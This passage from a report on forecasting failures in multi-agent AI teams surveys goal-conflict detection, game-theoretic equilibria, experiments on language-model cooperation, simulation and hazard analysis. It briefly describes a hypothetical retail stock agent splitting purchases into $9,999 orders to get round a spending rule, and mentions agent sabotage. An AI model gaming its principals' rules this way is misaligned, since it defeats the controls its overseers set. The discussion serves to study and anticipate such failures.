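The definition is also too broad. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that for two goals, "exactly one of them is met" is a boundary condition. The proof assumes little more than that each goal can be met without the other. By this standard, "write in British English" and "finish by Friday" diverge, because an agent could do either alone. Xia and colleagues built a program that exploits the form of the definition and runs more than a thousand times faster than earlier ones. They concluded, however, that most of the conditions it finds, like most found by earlier methods, are of little use to an engineer.

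Their second program uses a stricter test, which is much closer to what a forecaster means by a conflict. It requires a boundary condition to be a single sequence of events. The program takes one run that breaks only the first goal and another that breaks only the second, and tries to merge them. The two runs may differ in one variable at one step but must otherwise be compatible. In the mine, one run has high water followed by the pump staying off, and the other has methane followed by the pump coming on. They differ only in the pump, so the program merges them into "high water and methane", after which a goal is broken whether the pump is on or off. The British English and Friday goals yield no such pair, because the two runs differ in both the language and the date.

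### How likely is a boundary condition?

Van Lamsweerde's definition requires only that a boundary condition can occur, but a forecast needs the probability that it will. Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting*, estimate this probability without any data about the world. They write each possible run as a string in which each character records the state of every variable at one step. A program counts the strings of length k that fit the known facts and how many of these first reach the boundary condition at step k. The estimate is the second count divided by the first.

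They applied the method to six specifications from the literature. The table gives the estimate for each boundary condition, in the same order in both columns.

| Specification | After 1 step | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 22%, 0% | 0%, 6.2% |
| Cash machine | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.4%, 4.8% |
| TCP (an internet protocol) | 33%, 22% | 37.5%, 25% |
| London Ambulance Service | 70% | 0% |
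| Railway crossing | 44% | 0% |
| Telephone | 0% | 4.7% |

Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues advise engineers to deal first with the condition that has the higher long-run figure, but this advice is questionable. The first mine-pump condition is high water with methane. If the four combinations of the two sensors are equally likely at each step, the chance that this condition first occurs at step 1 is 1/4, at step 2 it is 3/4 × 1/4, or 19%, and at step 10 it is about 2%. The published estimates are close to these numbers. They fall towards zero because the condition has probably happened already. The chance that it happens at least once in the first ten steps is 94%.

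The figures that stay level have a different problem. For TCP, the first condition is estimated at 37.5% at every step from the second onwards. These estimates apparently include repeat occurrences, because three of them add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if they counted only first occurrences.

Luo and colleagues found another reason to doubt the mine-pump ranking. The second condition, with its steady 6.2%, covers five circumstances. In four of them, the water is high and the pump is off at the next step, so the controller has broken the flooding goal without any conflict forcing it to. When they removed these four, the ranking reversed.

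Counting also treats every combination of events as equally likely. If high water and methane each occur 1% of the time and are independent, they coincide at one step in 10,000, but counting gives one in four. Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues designed the method for projects without data on event frequencies, and did not compare their estimates with how often any real system failed. A forecaster with even rough records of how often each event happens should use those instead.

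### Agents with written plans

Agents with compatible goals can still obstruct each other through the plans they choose. Researchers have studied this problem within a single agent that has several goals and selects from a library of written plans. *Avoiding Resource Conflicts in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Winikoff and colleagues, 2002) dealt with competition for resources, and *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) dealt with plans whose effects undo one another. The same comparison of plans can be made between agents.

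The method summarises the least and the most that each goal could need. Suppose the coder can run a quick test that takes 3 hours on a shared server or a full test that takes 8. The reviewer's checks take 4 or 6 hours, depending on its plan. Together they need between 7 and 14 hours. If 10 hours are available, the agents might clash, but they can avoid it by choosing suitable plans. If only 6 are available, they will clash whichever plans they choose.

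Effects can be compared in a similar way. The coder's full test may require the code to stay unchanged while it runs, and the reviewer may have a plan that inserts corrections directly into the code. If all the reviewer's plans do this, they will interfere with the test whenever the two overlap, but if only some do, interference is only possible. The comparison identifies the resource or step at which the team will get stuck, so it comes closer to predicting a failure mode than a single conflict score does.

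These summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) describes a way to avoid them by translating the plans into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move as steps take place. Agent platforms lagged behind this research, and Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, called them "surprisingly naive" about interactions between goals.

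A language-model agent usually makes up its plan as it goes, so there is no library of plans to summarise. A forecaster can still add up known limits, such as server time or a shared budget. But comparing plans would have revealed that the retail company's stock agent was splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999 only if someone had already listed order-splitting as a plan.

### Checking for failure in equilibrium

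Rational verification combines written goals with game theory, assuming that the agents around a system pursue their own goals. Ordinary verification checks whether the system can ever break a rule, often assuming that everything around it is hostile. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates the hostile assumption with a car whose best strategy is to stay locked in a garage, because every driver in the world is conspiring to kill its passenger.

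In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) give each agent a goal written in logic. An agent prefers any run that meets its goal to any run that doesn't. The central problem is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium produces a run with a given property, such as "the change is never released". To check whether every equilibrium produces such a run, we look for one that doesn't.

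Suppose the coder's goal is to have its change released eventually, and the reviewer's goal is that no defective change is released. The coder can fix the defect or leave it, and the reviewer can approve the change or keep objecting. In one equilibrium, the coder fixes the defect, the reviewer approves, and both meet their goals. In another, the reviewer keeps objecting whatever the coder does, and the coder fixes nothing. Neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, because the coder cannot get a release while the reviewer objects, and the reviewer has already met its goal since nothing defective is released. Deadlock therefore occurs in some equilibria but not all.

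The company might try to remove the deadlock by telling the reviewer to eventually approve any fixed change, but deadlock is still a Nash equilibrium. The coder leaves the defect because the reviewer would reject a fix, and since no fix arrives, the reviewer never breaks its new instruction. The reviewer's threat to reject a fix is not credible, because carrying it out would defeat the reviewer's own goal. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept, excludes equilibria that depend on such threats, so it rules out the deadlock. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) acknowledges that stricter concepts would exclude some Nash equilibria, but defends the Nash equilibrium as a natural starting point. A forecaster's choice of concept can therefore determine whether deadlock counts as a possible failure.

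The computation can be extremely slow. For goals in linear temporal logic, the language of the mine-pump example, Gutierrez and colleagues describe the problem as 2EXPTIME-complete, which means the time required can grow as an exponential of an exponential. If a problem of size n took 2^(2^n) steps, size 5 would take about 4 billion and size 6 about 18 quintillion. They show that the time grows only polynomially if the number of agents is fixed and the goals and the property all have the simpler form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening".

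When agents cannot observe everything, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. This applies to teams whose members hold confidential data for different organisations. Even when an answer is available, it is only a yes or a no, and the probability that a real team will end up in the bad equilibrium must be estimated separately.

### Inferring objectives from behaviour

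When nobody has written the objectives down, or when the agents may not be following the written ones, a forecaster can try to infer the agents' objectives from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for payoffs that would make an agent's observed choices the best ones available. Each choice gives an inequality. For example, if the coder rushes when it could have worked carefully, rushing must be worth at least as much to it as careful work in that situation.

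Many payoffs satisfy such inequalities. Setting every payoff to zero satisfies all of them, because then no choice is better than any other. Even if we require strict preferences, the payoffs that fit can differ greatly. Suppose that in many observations the coder always rushes and the reviewer always contests every line, whatever the other does. All three sets of payoffs below, with the coder's payoff listed first, fit this record.

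| | Shared objective | Prisoner's Dilemma | Opposed objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, restrained review | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Careful work, every line contested | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Rushed work, restrained review | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Rushed work, every line contested | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Payoff correlation | 1 | −0.69 | −1 |

The same record of behaviour is consistent with no conflict, severe conflict or total conflict. The agents are getting exactly what they both want if they share an objective, but are stuck with an outcome they both dislike if they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

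Many methods assume that agents make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, so the frequency of mistakes shows how much an agent gains by each choice. Enough data could therefore rule out the opposed objectives, where rushing always gains the coder 2.5. But more data cannot distinguish the first two columns, because in both, rushing gains the coder 2 against a restrained reviewer and 1 against one that contests everything, and the reviewer's gains are also the same. The columns differ only in the nonstrategic part of the payoffs, the part set by the other agent's choice alone.

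To observe that part, we have to let an agent influence its partner. The company could let the coder give up some of its score in exchange for a restrained reviewer. A coder with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs would give up a small amount, while a coder with the shared objective would refuse the exchange even if it lost no points. Records of ordinary work may contain few choices like this.

Inferring objectives from behaviour also depends on how competent we assume the agents are. A reviewer may contest every line to protect its record, or because it has misunderstood which defects count as serious. If we assume it makes no mistakes, we will take the misunderstanding for a difference in objectives and report a conflict where a clearer instruction would have solved the problem.

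### Screening the instructions of language-model agents

In principle, a program could translate the instructions of every agent in a team into logical goals, search for boundary conditions and warn the operator before the work starts. The translation is probably the weakest step. Van Lamsweerde (2001), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, notes that goals are usually implicit and that engineers have to draw them out by asking how and why. He also distinguishes goals that engineers can verify from "soft" goals, which have no clear test for whether they have been met. "Deliver quickly without lowering quality" contains two soft goals, so a program has to choose a deadline and a quality standard before it can find any boundary condition, and its choices may create or remove the conflict.

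Van Lamsweerde mentions a simpler rule for designers, to avoid giving an agent a goal incompatible with one it already has. The software company follows this rule by assigning coding and review to different agents. This moves the conflict between speed and caution from inside one agent to between two, so a screen that reads each prompt separately would miss it.

Researchers have only begun to apply formal methods to such teams. As of August 2026, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reported no known work that used formal verification to check that language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its software checks individual messages while the agents negotiate and does not try to prove anything about all possible runs. It can detect a broken rule as it happens, but a forecast would have to identify the problem beforehand.

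None of these studies measured the precision or recall of a screen for conflicting prompts. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that receive a warning. In the company's invented records, conflicting scores used as a warning of failure would have 60% precision (24 of 40 warnings) and 80% recall (24 of 30 failures). These figures would not measure whether a program can recognise a conflict. To test that, people would have to label the instructions independently, before seeing how the teams performed. The test set should also include reviewers that are critical only because of their role, since a program could achieve high recall by flagging every instruction to find fault.

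## How does a known conflict become a forecast?

Once a forecaster knows what each agent wants, the remaining problem is to work out what the agents will do. Game theorists solve for the equilibria of the agents' payoffs, as they have also done for human disputes. Researchers who can run the agents can instead simulate them, collect the results in a payoff table and analyse that table. Experts can also go through the possible failures and judge which ones the conflict makes likely. (Some researchers skip objectives altogether and fit statistical models to the structure of the team.)

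### Solving for equilibria

In a Cournot game, agents compete by choosing quantities. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, use a version with buyers that is simple enough to solve by hand. Two agents buy the same good. Each unit is worth 15 to either of them, and the price per unit equals the total quantity they buy. If one agent buys x and the other buys y, the first agent's payoff is:

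payoff = 15x − x(x + y)

A forecaster can proceed in four steps:

1. Find each agent's best reply to the other. For a given y, the first agent does best with x = (15 − y)/2.
2. Find the quantities that are best replies to each other. These are 5 units each, which gives each agent a payoff of 25.
3. Find the best joint outcome. If each agent buys 3.75 units, each gets about 28.1.
4. Describe the failure. The agents will buy a third more than is good for them as a pair, and lose 11% of the payoff they could have had.

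This forecast takes little work and is precise enough to be easily proved wrong. But it assumes that each agent cares only about its stated payoff and that the agents meet once. If they meet for a known number of rounds, each should still buy 5 units in the last round, because the other can no longer retaliate. That makes restraint pointless in the second-last round too, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. If the end is uncertain and the agents care enough about later rounds, buying 3.75 units throughout can also be an equilibrium, so the forecaster needs some other way to choose between the two.

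### Do language-model agents play the equilibrium?

Yao and colleagues gave this game to agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. They also tested a resource-allocation game, in which each agent pays its bid and receives a share of a resource in proportion to that bid. In the two-agent example, the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource, and each agent's payoff rises to 0.9.

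The outcome depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their choices slowly, and their behaviour depended on their first choices. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, play became unstable.

The agents did cooperate in the resource game under another prompt, but that prompt included an explanation that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, along with advice to bid low, match a low bid and punish a high one. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and information that the game is not zero-sum. The experiment is better evidence that Gemini can carry out a cooperative strategy than that it will produce one without such advice.

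The agents' written reasoning often referred to fairness, and Yao and colleagues built this into a payoff function that they fitted to the agents' choices:

fitted payoff = own payoff + θ × (others' estimated payoffs) − (γ/2) × (squared differences between the agent's choice and the others')

An agent with θ = γ = 0 values only its own payoff. With θ = 1, it values the others' payoffs as much as its own. A positive γ penalizes it for choosing a different quantity from the others. For two agents with γ = 0, this objective is equivalent to the earlier mix of an agent's own score and the team's, with θ = (1 − α)/(1 + α).

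In one run of the buying game, both agents began at the equilibrium of 5 units. The first agent then cut its purchase to 4 while the second stayed at 5, which implies a θ of 0.4 for the first. By round 5 both bought 3.75, which implies a θ of 1 for each. A forecast based on the stated payoffs would have been right about round 1 and increasingly wrong after that.

The fitted function describes this run, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would predict another. First, a single choice cannot determine both weights, θ and γ. In round 6 the experimenters made the second agent buy 5.625 units, and the first agent bought 5. Yao and colleagues assume that θ fell to zero, which makes γ equal to 1, and they interpret this as punishment. But a γ of zero and a θ of about −0.11 (slight spite) fit the same choice equally well.

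The second reason is that their rule for how θ changes over time does not match their figures. The rule multiplies θ by the share of rounds remaining, so θ cannot equal 1 after the first round, but the fitted value in round 5 is 1. They also derived the rule from the runs it describes and did not test it on held-out runs, so it is a retrodiction.

Their observations about when cooperation broke down are more useful to a forecaster. It failed when the agents could see only the total of everyone's choices, when one agent valued the good much more than the other, and in the last round. An operator can check for all three conditions before the work starts. The first is surprising because an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff, so equilibrium analysis would give no reason to expect that hiding individual choices would matter.

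*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which compared 25 models across 38 games. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the second version of the coder and reviewer's game (5, 3, 1 and 0). The models knew the number of rounds, so backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round.

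| Model | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |

A forecast of constant defection would have been almost perfect for GPT-5 Nano but wrong about most of Claude Opus 4.6's choices. For Gemini 3 Pro, it would have been right about the last round but wrong about more than half of the earlier choices. If the software company relied only on its scoring rules, it would make the same forecast for all three models.

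Equilibrium predictions were more accurate when cooperation was not involved. In matching pennies, for example, the models played close to the equilibrium, and scores for competitive play differed little between models. Equilibrium analysis is therefore more useful for forecasting how these agents will compete than for forecasting whether they will give up something for the team.

Cooperation also changed between model versions. Affonso found that it fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose among Google's, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A forecast for a team is therefore out of date once the operator upgrades the model, even if the instructions stay the same.

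Human behaviour is also an unreliable substitute for equilibrium when forecasting what models will do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally cooperated more than people over 100 rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested older Qwen 2.5 models in a game where each player can contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions typically decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also kept contributing in a round the prompt identified as the last.

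### Changing the stakes without changing the game

If an agent cares only about its payoffs, multiplying all of them by ten should not change its behaviour, because this changes only the units. If its behaviour does change, something else is affecting its choices.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this in 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, and each agent has to keep its total penalty low. Two cooperators get a penalty of 2 each and two defectors get 6 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. The K-index (0.4), payoff correlation and potentialness are the same at every scale, so none of them could have predicted a difference between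 scales.

All five models changed their behaviour. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average rate of cooperation across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Because the models moved in different directions, the average over all five varied by only 15 percentage points, while three of the models each varied by more. A forecaster who used this average would underestimate how much the choice of units matters for a team of Grok agents.

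The experiment also showed that a forecaster can be wrong to expect more defection from agents told they are selfish. Each prompt included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini reversed this, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish.

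Han and colleagues consider several explanations, including the rarity of small decimals in text and the parts of the prompt that do not scale with the penalties, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them. The experiment was also narrow, since every model played only against itself and always in the interrogation story. Comparisons between languages are unreliable because the Arabic and Chinese prompts told agents to maximise a reward while listing penalties. This wording does not explain the effect of scale, however, because it was the same at every scale within each language.

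*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had already found models moving in opposite directions, in an earlier experiment with three scales and older models. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large became more selfish as they grew.

Huynh and colleagues also ran a game in which changing the payoffs did alter the incentives. Three agents each decided whether to put 10 points into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally. A contributor gets back a third of its multiplied contribution, so it loses 6.33 points by contributing at the lowest multiplier and 0.33 at the highest. In equilibrium nobody contributes at any of these multipliers, yet all the models contributed more as the multiplier rose. A forecaster could have used the payoffs to predict which version would produce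 more cooperation, but would have predicted the amount poorly.

For the software company, this suggests using the scoring rules to compare designs rather than to produce the 60% in Monday's forecast. The company could reasonably predict fewer disputes if it reduced the coder's reward for rushing, but it would have to run the actual agents to estimate how many there will be. It should also run them with the scores written in different units, because a forecast that changes with the units depends on something other than the conflict.

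### Building a payoff table from simulations

Empirical game-theoretic analysis replaces stated payoffs with measured ones. Researchers have used it since at least the early 2000s for systems too complicated to solve directly. They choose a few strategies for each agent, run every combination many times and record the average payoffs in a table. They can then analyse this table as they would the Prisoner's Dilemma, treating each strategy as a single choice.

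*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to learning agents in a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself.

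Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent was removed after being hit. Under each combination, they trained two agents by trial and error for 40 million steps, then measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were present. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful and removal was short.

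They call the removal time the cost of conflict. The agent that is hit bears this cost, while the other agent gains more time alone with the apples, which explains why costlier fights were not rarer in the second result. A forecaster told that conflict is costly therefore needs to know which agent bears the cost.

To build the payoff table, they treated agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They sampled agents from the two groups and had them play in every pairing. The average scores became the payoffs T, R, P and S in a two-by-two game. They repeated this for each combination of apple supply and removal time.

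Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent gains by removing a peaceful rival and taking all the apples. It also does better by fighting an aggressive rival than by staying peaceful, because two fighters take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples. Neither motive appears in the rules, which only award points for apples, so the table shows a conflict that is hard to see in the stated objective.

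A second game, Wolfpack, showed that the payoff table cannot predict everything. In it, two agents hunt a third, and both score if they are close together at the capture. Like Gathering, Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, among other types. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. A forecaster with only the two payoff tables would have expected the same change in both games. The likely reason for the difference is that larger networks made the harder skill in each game easier to learn, which was aiming at a rival in Gathering and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack.

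*Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) uses a Conflict game in which two players have two options each and one number sets how far their goals diverge. When it is zero, both players want to choose the same option. As it rises, one of them increasingly prefers the choices to differ. Above 2.625, their goals are completely opposed, and the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomize their choices.

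Two agents learned together in 25 separate runs at each level of conflict. As conflict grew, the highest total reward the pair could achieve first fell. It then rose again, because one player came to gain more from a mismatch than the two together could gain from a match. The agents stayed close to this maximum while it was falling, so moderate conflict caused little loss beyond the unavoidable fall in the maximum itself. They fell short once it began to rise, when reaching it required one player to give way for nothing in return.

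When Schmid and colleagues let the agents pay each other for particular choices, the total stayed at or near the best possible at every level of conflict. This suggests that a forecaster should ask both how far the agents' goals diverge and whether the agents can compensate each other. The coder, for instance, cannot share its score with a reviewer that lets a change through.

Both papers predate the current generation of language-model agents, and their results are mostly retrodictions. Leibo and colleagues set out to test whether scarcity would cause conflict, but did not predict how much aggression each setting would produce. They built their payoff tables from agents they had already trained. Schmid and colleagues likewise trained agents at each level of conflict and then described the resulting curve. Neither paper reports a held-out test. For Gathering, researchers could use the results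 from half the settings to predict how much agents would fire in the other half, recording their predictions before training any agents there.

Simulation suits language-model teams because nobody has to guess how the agents weigh fairness or respond to small decimals. Reid and colleagues call it "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" and advise running the agents with the same prompts and tools they will have in deployment. They also recommend repeating each run, because results vary, and rewording the prompts without changing their meaning.

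Suppose the software company simulates 40 releases and 12 end with at least a fifth of the changes still in review. The simulated failure rate is 30%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. The real release will also differ from the simulation. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for this by multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. A factor of 2 would give the 60% in Monday's forecast. This is a sensible precaution for someone deciding whether to deploy a team, but it is a poor way to get an accurate probability, because the factor is a judgement, it can only raise the estimate, and a factor of 4 would give an impossible 120%.

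Simulation can also miss rare failures. If a certain kind of sabotage happens in 1% of releases, 40 runs have about a two-in-three chance of containing no example of it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend provoking failures deliberately, for instance by adding a malfunctioning agent. This can show that a failure is possible, but the failure rate under provocation does not predict the rate in ordinary work.

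### Hazard analysis by experts

Structured hazard analysis is one way to choose which failures to simulate. Experts describe the system, list the ways it could fail and look for evidence about how likely each one is. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation where Reid and several colleagues work, published such a method for language-model teams in 2025. The method covers teams within a single organisation and treats mixed motives as one of six failure modes.

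For mixed motives, an analyst compares how well each agent meets its own targets with the result for the organisation. Reid and colleagues apply this method to their hypothetical retailer, where one agent's goal is to keep shelves full and the other's is to save cash. The analyst would simulate several months of purchasing and record both agents' performance against their targets, along with the company's profit. A separate language model would label each change to an order as collaborative, adversarial or an attempt to get round a rule. If split orders and "critical" labels become more common while both agents keep meeting their targets, the conflict is probably harming the company.

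The analyst can also test the agents' preferences directly by asking them to choose between their own benefit and the group's. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may choose differently in real work, and that greed in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over to a complex negotiation. The payoff-scaling results support this warning, since an agent's choices can change even within the same game.

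Because of such doubts, the method does not rely on any single test. It recommends four stages:

1. simple simulations that look for early signs of trouble
2. tests in an isolated but realistic copy of the workplace
3. a small pilot with extra human oversight
4. full deployment with monitoring

Each stage exposes the organisation to more harm than the last, so the aim is to find failures while they are still minor and reversible. The conclusions of each stage also serve as a forecast that the next stage tests, and the analyst should investigate any disagreement before continuing. If the simulation predicts that 30% of releases will stall and only 10% do so in the pilot, the simulation may overstate the problem. The comparison is imperfect, because the extra oversight in a pilot can hide problems that will appear when that oversight is reduced.

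*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August report for the Australian government, extends the analysis to teams that cross organisational boundaries. It distinguishes risk factors, which make a failure more likely, from the failures themselves. An organisation can have a risk factor and still succeed. A conflict of objectives fits this description of a risk factor well.

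The next question in the report is who can prevent the failure. If one company runs both the coder and the reviewer, it can change how both are scored. If the coder belongs to a supplier and the reviewer to its customer, neither company can change both, so they have to agree on shared rules. In open environments, such as the public internet, there may be nobody with the authority to set rules. The same two objectives could therefore justify different forecasts depending on who controls the agents.

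The Gradient Institute's reports include no record of scored forecasts, so they do not show how well these methods predict failure. The retailer is invented, which leaves no outcome to compare with the analysis. The 2025 report acknowledges that there is little data on real failures, partly because organisations fear that publicising them would harm their reputations. It tells analysts to check whether their measurements before deployment predict what happens afterwards. This is the right test, but each organisation has to carry it out for itself. The 2026 report also leaves each organisation to weigh the risks and choose its controls.

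Scoring such forecasts would be difficult even with good records. An analyst who predicts a deadlock will usually try to prevent it, and if the release then goes out on time, either the forecast was wrong or the prevention may have worked. To tell which, the company would need to record the probability of deadlock with and without the planned change, and leave some comparable teams unchanged. There may also be few teams to compare. In discussions with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding, and that many systems with several agents had only one active at a time.

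## How accurate have forecasts of human conflicts been?

Forecasts of human disputes have a scored record, which hazard analysis lacks. Researchers have described real conflicts and each party's aims to people who did not know the outcomes, then compared their predictions with what happened. These tests therefore show how much knowing the parties' opposing aims helps people predict outcomes. In the main series of tests, game theorists did about as well as students who simply used their judgement, and both groups were close to chance. Students who acted out the disputes were right about twice as often. Laboratory games add evidence on how well payoffs predict cooperation.

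### Six disputes and their outcomes

In the late 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, wanted to know how rival generators would behave in a new market. They role-played the rivals' managers but ignored the result because they found it implausible. They then tried game theory, which one of them later described as "no help at all". The rivals went on to behave as they had in the role-play. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes this case and tests whether it was typical. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, had looked for earlier evidence by writing to 474 addresses of game theorists, but none of the 18 replies contained any of substance.

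Green used six real disputes:

- **Artists' Protest.** Dutch artists staged a sit-in at a museum to demand government subsidies. The government gave in.
- **Distribution Channel.** An appliance maker asked a supermarket chain to sell its products. The chain made a long-term commitment.
- **55% Pay Plan.** American football players and team owners disagreed over how to share revenue. The players held a long strike.
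- **Zenith Investment.** Managers at a steel company had to decide whether to buy no new plants, one or two. They bought two.
- **Panalba Drug Policy.** A regulator asked a drug company to withdraw a product it suspected was unsafe. The board refused and fought the ban.
- **Nurses Dispute.** Nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller rise than it had given to other hospital staff. The two sides compromised.

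For each dispute, forecasters read a description and chose from a fixed list of possible decisions. Most of the forecasters who used unaided judgement were students. The 21 game theorists had a median of about six years' experience. The role-players, also mostly students, each took one party's role and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In the Nurses Dispute, two people played managers, two played union representatives and one played a mediator, whom the two sides had to accept if they hadn't settled after 30 minutes.

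The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision. The averages give each dispute equal weight.

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Distribution Channel | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Zenith Investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Panalba Drug Policy | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
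| Nurses Dispute | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

These figures come from 207 unaided forecasts, 99 forecasts by game theorists, and 158 forecasts by groups of role-players. In two disputes, the unaided forecasts did far worse than chance, so the forecasters were misled by their understanding of what the parties wanted.

The game theorists' advantage over unaided judgement depends almost entirely on Panalba. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, excluded this case in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) because all the role-players sat on the same board and nobody represented the consumers or the regulator. In the other five disputes, where the parties interacted, accuracy was 27% for unaided judgement, 28% for game theorists and 61% for role-players, with chance at 28%. Armstrong proposed the name "simulated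 interaction" for this kind of role-playing.

### Predicting a decision and predicting a failure

The accuracy of these forecasts depends partly on how finely the list of options divides the outcomes. In the 55% Pay Plan, 88% of the game theorists predicted a strike, but they split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one, so only 29% were right. If the question had been only whether there would be a strike, 88% would have been right. But three of the four options were strikes, so random choice would have predicted a strike 75% of the time.

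The Zenith case is the closest to a conflict within a team, because its managers belonged to one committee but were competing for resources and status. Role-players predicted the purchase of two plants far more often than game theorists did, although this decision was not necessarily a failure. Such managers could also disagree because they expect different demand for steel, even if they all want the best result for the company. The scores do not separate disagreement over the task from opposed interests. A forecaster predicting whether a team will fail needs to tell them apart, since better information can resolve a disagreement over the task without changing anyone's objective.

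Role-plays can also reveal the risk of a failure that occurs in only a minority of them. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a publisher and the International Institute of Forecasters. The contract was cancelled in 42% of role-plays, while unaided forecasters put the chance of cancellation at 12%. The real negotiation ended in cancellation, which would be costly for both sides. A forecaster who reported only the most common role-play result would have predicted an agreement, even though the 42% was a good reason for the parties to take precautions.

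### Was it a fair test of game theory?

Green asked the game theorists to use their expertise, but many seem to have drawn on it very little. Five economics students read the game theorists' short explanations of their methods and rated, from 0 to 10, how far each had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts rated 3 or higher were right 42% of the time and the others 37%, not a significant difference. Green argues that the experts knew what he expected of them, so any who did not apply game theory must have thought it unsuitable or too much work.

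This is a reasonable defence of the study as a test of whom to ask for forecasts, but the study did not test equilibrium analysis, because nobody had to write down payoffs and solve for the equilibria. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, accepts that formal game theory remains untested and suggests a study that would require the experts to provide their models.

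Game theorists worked alone and spent nearly 40 minutes on each dispute, while a Zenith role-play occupied ten people for up to an hour. More time did not seem to help the game theorists, who were right in 36% of the forecasts that took up to 25 minutes and 40% of those that took more than 40 minutes. Green estimates that a role-play with six students would cost about as much as one game theorist's forecast, because an hour of a student's time costs at most a sixth as much as an hour of an expert's.

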